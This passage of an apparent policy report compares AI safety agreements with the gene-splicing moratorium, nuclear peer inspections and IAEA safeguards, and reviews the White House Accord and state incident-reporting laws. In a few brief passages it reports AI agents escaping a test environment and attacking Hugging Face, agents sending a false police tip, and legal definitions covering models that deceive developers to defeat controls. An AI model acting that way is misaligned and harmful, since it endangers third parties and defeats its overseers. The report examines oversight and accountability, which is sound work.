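With *C* = 10, *D* = 15 and *P* = 6, the right-hand side is 5/9. If the race has a 2% chance of ending each month, the agreement is stable as long as rivals notice a breach within 29 months, so an inspection every two years would be enough. If the chance is 20%, rivals must notice within two months. Developers who think the race is nearly over therefore need very frequent inspections, or some other reason to keep their word.

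Each company that joins an agreement is another that could break it. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 74% with six companies and 8% with 50. In practice, companies don't act independently, because they watch and copy one another, and some keep promises because they believe in the danger or fear the law. Large agreements can still last, as the nuclear industry's has with more than 50 members.

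### The moratorium on gene splicing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked biologists everywhere to join a moratorium, or temporary halt, on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do, which gave the halt a purpose and a likely end.

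In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They disagreed for three days about how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were. On the last evening, lawyers explained what a scientist might have to pay if an organism escaped and hurt someone. The next day, nearly everyone accepted the organisers' statement. Under it, most experiments could resume with containment that matched the estimated hazard, but a few would have to wait, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

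Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium, and no serious breach has come to light. It helped that few laboratories had the skills, and that most of them depended on the NIH or, in Britain, the Medical Research Council, which could withdraw funding from a laboratory that ignored the letter. Stanley Cohen at Stanford had one of the few suitable plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. He sent it only to researchers who promised not to do the riskiest experiments with it.

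The reward for a forbidden experiment was scientific credit, which a biologist could get only by publishing and so revealing the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a shortcut it never discloses. The biologists also gave up little, because the full halt lasted about seven months and nobody had a product waiting.

Commercial competition soon made restraint harder. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard team to copy the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. The San Francisco team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The breach was technical, since the NIH certified the original plasmid a few months later, but the public learned of it only that autumn, from a journalist.

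### Who and what Asilomar left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Journalists attended the conference but agreed to publish nothing until it was over. People who lived near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the higher-risk experiments there. A panel of residents heard evidence for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, rather than banning it as some scientists had expected the public to do.

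The organisers also left out deliberate misuse and the genetic alteration of people. Berg defended this by saying that there was too little time and that such uses seemed remote. He was wrong about weapons, since in 1974 the Soviet Union had founded Biopreparat, which secretly developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argued in 2015 that the Asilomar approach lets scientists decide what counts as a risk.

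The narrow agenda probably helped 140 people agree in four days, but an agreement to prevent accidents would not restrain a government that wanted a dangerous organism.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sets standards above the legal minimum and sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. Some inspectors are engineers on loan from other utilities, so they know where to look. The team spends about two weeks watching the control room, the maintenance crews and the training. The utility's chief executive then gets a confidential report, and the plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

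Once a year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathers the chief executives of its member utilities and shows them one another's ratings by name. INPO does not fine anyone, but Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that executives dreaded a poor rating in front of their peers.

An accident at one nuclear plant can harm every company that runs one. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for months and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country. Suppose 100 reactors are equally likely to have an accident, and any accident would threaten them all. For a utility that owns one reactor, 99% of the danger comes from reactors it does not run, which gives it a strong reason to make other companies careful. It has a weaker reason to be careful itself, because the others get most of the benefit of its precautions.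 A shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason to want inspections, but they still need to be inspected.

The utilities were also not competing with each other. Most were regional monopolies whose prices state regulators controlled, so a company could warn the others about a faulty valve without losing customers. AI companies compete for customers and could lose some by sharing what they know.

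### What happened at Peach Bottom

From the early 1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Managers promised improvements but did not make them. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the utility's board that senior management was to blame and that its recovery plan was inadequate. Within months the company's chairman and president had left.

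Peer pressure had failed for years and worked only once the plant was closed and losing money. Rees gives the NRC much of the credit for INPO's influence, since an operator who ignored INPO might have to deal with the NRC, which could close the plant. Insurers also paid attention to INPO's ratings.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew about problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but the plant's neighbours did not. The industry defends such secrecy by arguing that operators admit mistakes more freely in private. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports from the public.

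American nuclear plants improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement was not all due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

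### AI promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. In late 2025, the evaluator METR found 12 published policies to compare, so several signatories had apparently not published one.

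Some of the frameworks also let a developer change its commitments in response to what its competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

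The argument for exit clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available. This is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist who already has one source of help gains little from another. It is much less plausible for accidents, because each developer's system can escape independently of the others. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Also, if every company has an exit clause, they can all end up lowering their standards to match the least careful developer's.

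Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, less careful developers will take the lead. But the remaining promise applies mainly when the company is well ahead, which is when pausing is easiest.

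### Pauses and the call for pacing

Companies sometimes stop without any agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did later that year. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August because of the Astra models' possible cyber capability. Anthropic reported the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools.

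These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Two weeks is a substantial delay when the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", as the former OpenAI safety leader David Robinson said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL. But unlike the biologists who agreed to wait, each company chose what to stop and when to start again. The pauses also came after something had gone wrong, much as a utility shuts down its own reactor after a fault.

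Many people inside the AI companies wanted a joint agreement to hold back. In July, senior staff at several leading companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, asking the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The letter refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

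On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets them out in detail. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass certain safety checks before further development. Developers might also limit the compute used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, such limits would be extended to other governments, with inspections.

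Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposals. The embedded evaluators are the most promising part of the proposals because each company can adopt them alone, and each one that does makes breaches easier to see.

However, existing voluntary testing has not been reliable. Mondaq reported that Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. This came out around the time Amodei was asking the industry to accept outside evaluators.

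### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

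The Accord is 308 words long and has no legal force. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the controls worked, and an independent committee of the board would oversee both. None of these measures slows development, so the Accord covers at most the first of Amodei's steps.

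The accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could embarrass a chief executive because it had rated every plant on the same scale. Reports from six auditors using six methods will be hard to compare. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators working for a company are also open to pressure from it.

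Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently failed. She said the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least had specific guidelines for tests and reports.

The government has since added some dates. President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks. Its 120-day term therefore runs until about 12 February 2027. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on these milestones, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

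| Date | What the companies agreed to do or aim for |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and have a board committee review compliance |

Deadlines make failure easier to notice, but the first one is for hiring the auditor. Faisal (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing either of the existing deadlines. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models. The "critical areas" that the controls must cover have also not yet been defined.

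The administration has nevertheless treated some duties as more than voluntary. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, the White House told the Associated Press that notification was "not optional". Such pressure may influence a company that wants the administration's goodwill, but it depends on the President's continued interest, and he has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

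### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

American competition law is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case safety would probably be no defence.

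In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that engineers who disagreed should take it up with Congress. An AI company would be making much the same case if it argued that competition leads to dangerous models.

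Subscribers to the companies' products sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of an illegal deal that makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so they must prove an agreement. This is difficult because much of the evidence reported so far is an essay and several public replies, and American courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof.

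Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which he said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been doing for weeks.

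The antitrust risk of cooperation depends on what developers do together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety talks with a 2014 government statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats. Telling a rival how a model escaped from its test environment is similar to sharing that kind of information. Agreeing on release dates or on how much compute to use is much closer to what cartels do. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI company with a concern, and the department can issue a letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. But the letter would bind only the department, so customers could still sue.

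A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk. If Congress limits training, companies can comply without an agreement among themselves. Courts have generally let competitors lobby together for legislation, so asking the government to slow everyone, as the July letter did, is legally safer than agreeing privately to slow down. Congress could instead grant an antitrust exemption that covers only named subjects, requires an official at every meeting and expires after a year or two. Companies would have to show that their talks had improved safety before the exemption was renewed.

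### Whether safety rules keep newcomers out

In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that firms seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

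Fixed compliance costs do fall harder on smaller companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% from one with sales of $100 million. AI Central, a newsletter, also argues, less convincingly, that developers who publish their model weights have no central organisation in which to embed an evaluator. Whoever trains a large model has staff and rents or owns a data centre, and an evaluator can work there until the weights are public.

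Private rule-making strengthens the suspicion, because newcomers cannot prepare for rules they are not allowed to read. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House discussed rules for frontier models with the leading companies in August and kept the results private, which angered smaller developers.

There are good replies to the objection that such rules keep out challengers, though. A rule can exempt small companies from its heavier duties, as California's does. A limit on the most advanced models would restrain the leaders first and give the companies behind them time to catch up. (It would also narrow the gaps between developers, which in Armstrong's model makes them less careful once the limit ends.) And a rule may be needed even if some companies profit from it. Large airlines can afford maintenance inspections more easily than small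 ones, but few people conclude that the inspections should stop.

Ferguson's description of the market supports the case for some common rule. In August he called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He meant this as good news, but this competition is also why no company wants to slow down first. Ferguson is right to object to incumbents writing the rules in private and enforcing them on everyone else. Public rules with a high size threshold answer most of that objection. Ferguson can press for them himself as one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

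### AI compared with the earlier agreements

| | Biologists, 1974–75 | Nuclear operators, from 1979 | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | A small number of laboratories | More than 50 utilities at first | Six signatories of the Accord |
| Shared reputation | Strong, since public alarm threatened the whole field | Very strong | Strong with governments, weaker with customers |
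| Ability to see breaches | Good, because scientists publish | Good, through inspections and shared ratings | Poor, though auditors and embedded evaluators may help |
| Regulator behind the agreement | Public funders, then the NIH guidelines | The NRC, which could close plants | None for the Accord itself |
| Reward for a breach | Scientific credit | Lower costs | A lead over rivals |

AI companies have the advantage of small numbers, but the nuclear case suggests that this is the least important factor. More than 50 nuclear utilities kept their agreement because they could see one another's results and an agency could shut them down. Vermeer likewise found that governance works better when it plans from the start for cooperation between public bodies and private companies. Six AI companies are in a weaker position than the utilities if they cannot see into one another's laboratories.

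The Hugging Face attack showed that one AI company's failure can hurt the others. Within months, officials were investigating several developers and customers were suing four of them. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic, whereas a household in Philadelphia could not buy its electricity from a better-run utility. An AI company may therefore gain sales from the same accident that brings it stricter regulation, so it has less reason than a utility does to help prevent accidents at other companies.

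As things stand, each of the Accord's auditors will report to the company that hired it, and a chief executive with poor results will not have to explain them to anyone outside the company. The six companies could make their board committees more useful with little effort by using the same auditor, or at least the same scale, and showing each chief executive the others' results. That would give them a rough equivalent of INPO's annual meeting. Sharing safety ratings should also raise fewer antitrust problems than sharing plans for the next model.

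## Finding out who is breaking the rules

The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House Accord can report only what they find. A developer that is cutting corners will rarely admit it, so someone has to investigate or someone who already knows has to report it. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience with both methods. Biologists have relied mostly on people reporting what they know, and in the best-known case nobody did so until it was too late.

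### Inspectors based at the plant

The NRC has kept its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. They have an office there and as much freedom to move around as an employee, and they choose what to look at. NRC rules forbid the plant to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The agency limits inspectors to about seven years at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

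Inspectors on site can still misread the evidence. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, acid ate into the reactor lid. Rust and dried acid had been clogging filters inside the containment building since 1999, and workers were changing some of them every day or two. The NRC's own review found that its inspectors knew about the clogged filters but did not connect them with a leak.

The NRC has also mishandled good information. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the agency that guards at the Peach Bottom plant were sleeping on duty. The NRC had shut the same plant in 1987 because its operators were sleeping on duty. This time it referred the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which investigated and found nothing. In September a television station told the agency about videos of sleeping guards, filmed by one of their colleagues. A regulator that lets the accused company investigate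 a tip should at least check the company's findings itself.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors have a harder job because they check on governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspections.

The government first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors then compare each design with the building, since an extra pipe could be used to remove material.

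The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. About once a year it measures everything in the plant and compares the result with its books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Between these counts, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records movements in places such as fuel storage ponds. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, although a broken seal does not prove theft. During their visits they also compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies and test a random sample of the material.

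The IAEA judges how much inspection is enough by two kinds of target, one for the amount of material and one for how quickly its loss should be detected. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). The time targets depend on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

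Accounting works well for fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, but badly for liquids and powders. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. The chance of an alarm would then reach 95% only if a thief took about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances would reduce the amount a thief would have to take to about 22 kilograms, still almost three significant quantities, but would produce more false alarms.

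In 2003 Japan reported that its older plant at Tokai had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its records implied after 25 years of operation. Japan later attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much plutonium the used fuel had contained, and the IAEA found no sign of diversion. At plants like these, inspectors have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and radiation monitors.

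### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors correctly concluded that all of it was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were working on uranium enrichment in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit, and at secret sites elsewhere.

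After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any work on nuclear weapons and admit inspectors wherever they wanted to go. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept a team out of one site. A few days later the team photographed trucks driving away with huge equipment while soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnetic fields. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then largely given them up as inefficient, so few analysts expected to find them in Iraq. The Iraqi government admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

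Iraq also planned to use the nuclear material it had declared. After the invasion of Kuwait, Iraqi scientists began a crash effort to extract enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards and build one bomb by April 1991. Inspections were six months apart, so the scientists might have removed the uranium before the next one. Inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

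More frequent visits to Tuwaitha's declared stores would have made the crash programme riskier, but they would not have revealed the calutrons. In response, the IAEA's board approved a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that may reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone.

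More than 140 countries have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and inspectors still need to know where to look. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. A government can also withdraw access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

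### The edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, tried to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. He used an AIDS support group to recruit couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Washing the sperm protects a baby from the father's infection, so the couples did not need gene editing for that. They wanted fertility treatment, which Chinese rules denied to people with HIV.

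In 2003, the Chinese health ministry forbade doctors to alter the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. According to the court that later convicted He Jiankui, he and two colleagues got around the ban by forging an ethics approval and having other men take blood tests in place of the fathers. Doctors who did not know the embryos had been edited implanted them. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018 and a third child the following year.

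Many people outside He Jiankui's laboratory knew about his project to create gene-edited babies. He Jiankui told several scientists in the United States, including Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, and the Stanford researchers Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected and asked to hear no more about it, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies. Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice University, was reportedly present when some of the volunteers gave their consent.

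Most of these scientists have said they disapproved, and some tried to talk He out of it. Their explanations for not reporting him are believable. He had spoken to them in confidence. Quake said he had told He to get ethical approval and understood that He had done so. Others thought he might listen to their advice. None of them had a clear duty to report him, and a scientist in California had no obvious office to call about an experiment in Shenzhen. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended setting up a confidential way to report unethical or illegal genome editing.

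The journalist Antonio Regalado broke the story in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November 2018, after finding documents about the trial in a public Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had registered it on 8 November, after the twins were born. Leading medical journals want trials registered, and he hoped to publish, so his wish for credit helped expose him. A clinic selling the same procedure in secret would have had no reason to register it.

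In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. His two colleagues received shorter sentences. China added a specific crime to its law only later.

### What AI developers must report

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

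| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
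| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| First public summary of incidents due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, large developers must also send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

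The shorter deadlines are also better drafted. In California, the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its conclusions.

The weakness is in the definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

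OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The attack would therefore probably be reportable only as deception, and lawyers could argue for months about whether it qualified. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger a report either, if nobody had yet been hurt. Nuclear operators have to report much smaller events. They usually have hours to tell the NRC that a safety system has failed or a reactor has shut down unexpectedly, even if no one was in danger. The NRC publishes the reports, which lets other plants check for the same fault.

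SB 53, by contrast, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary will leave out the companies' names. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, since a report might explain how to repeat an attack, but secrecy also removes a useful check. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory that studied dangerous germs, and the university broke the law by not telling federal regulators. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, found out the next year through a public records request, and the authorities then suspended the university's work on such germs. California could keep this check by publishing each report after a delay, with the dangerous details removed.

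Published safety frameworks already let outsiders find some breaches. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one alleged case. In May OpenAI published a framework that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the reports on OpenAI's next three major releases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to tests it had published under an older framework. According to the watchdog, the older framework does not cover loss of control.

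The Midas Project made its accusation against OpenAI without inspectors, using only two sets of public documents. But this method works best against developers that make precise promises. OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by never mentioning tiers, and other companies may now write vaguer frameworks.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for letting developers write their own frameworks at first, but not for accepting their reports without checking them. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) supports California's approach but concludes that the state will need stronger evaluation of models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

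### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what is being done. Every quarter, they must show the reports to their directors, except any director accused in them.

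The main gap in SB 53 is its definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but does not mention journalists, who exposed both He Jiankui and the sleeping guards.

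Outsiders are better placed under the law than the scientists He Jiankui confided in, because anyone may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Illinois copies California's whistleblower protections, which apply there from 1 January 2027, a year before audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York act has no section on whistleblowers.

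### Auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires more independence from auditors than the White House Accord does. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

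The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework, and how good its internal controls are, but does not decide whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent report. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send one to the state. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so they may not be able to tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or a failure. Giving them the full text in confidence would solve this.

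Someone also has to check the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) entry shows that California enacted a registration law for them on 9 September 2026. The state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may carry out the audits the law covers without registering. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. AB 1405 does not itself require developers to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law.

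Illinois will require companies to hire auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register has to exist. The legislature also weakened AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final law, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

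This is a concern because there are so few experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly. But if the people who write, enforce and comply with the rules all come from the same small group, a ban of a year or so would be a modest precaution.

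### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and Anthropic reportedly did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the Financial Times broke the story in September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter who said the decision had caused concern in the British government. Anthropic had reportedly let similar American organisations test the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that the model had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners.

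The limited release may have made an outside test seem less urgent, but a government would particularly want to examine a model with fewer safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". But it also reports that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that Anthropic had given it an earlier Mythos model in April. Skipping the test may therefore have been a single decision rather than a new policy.

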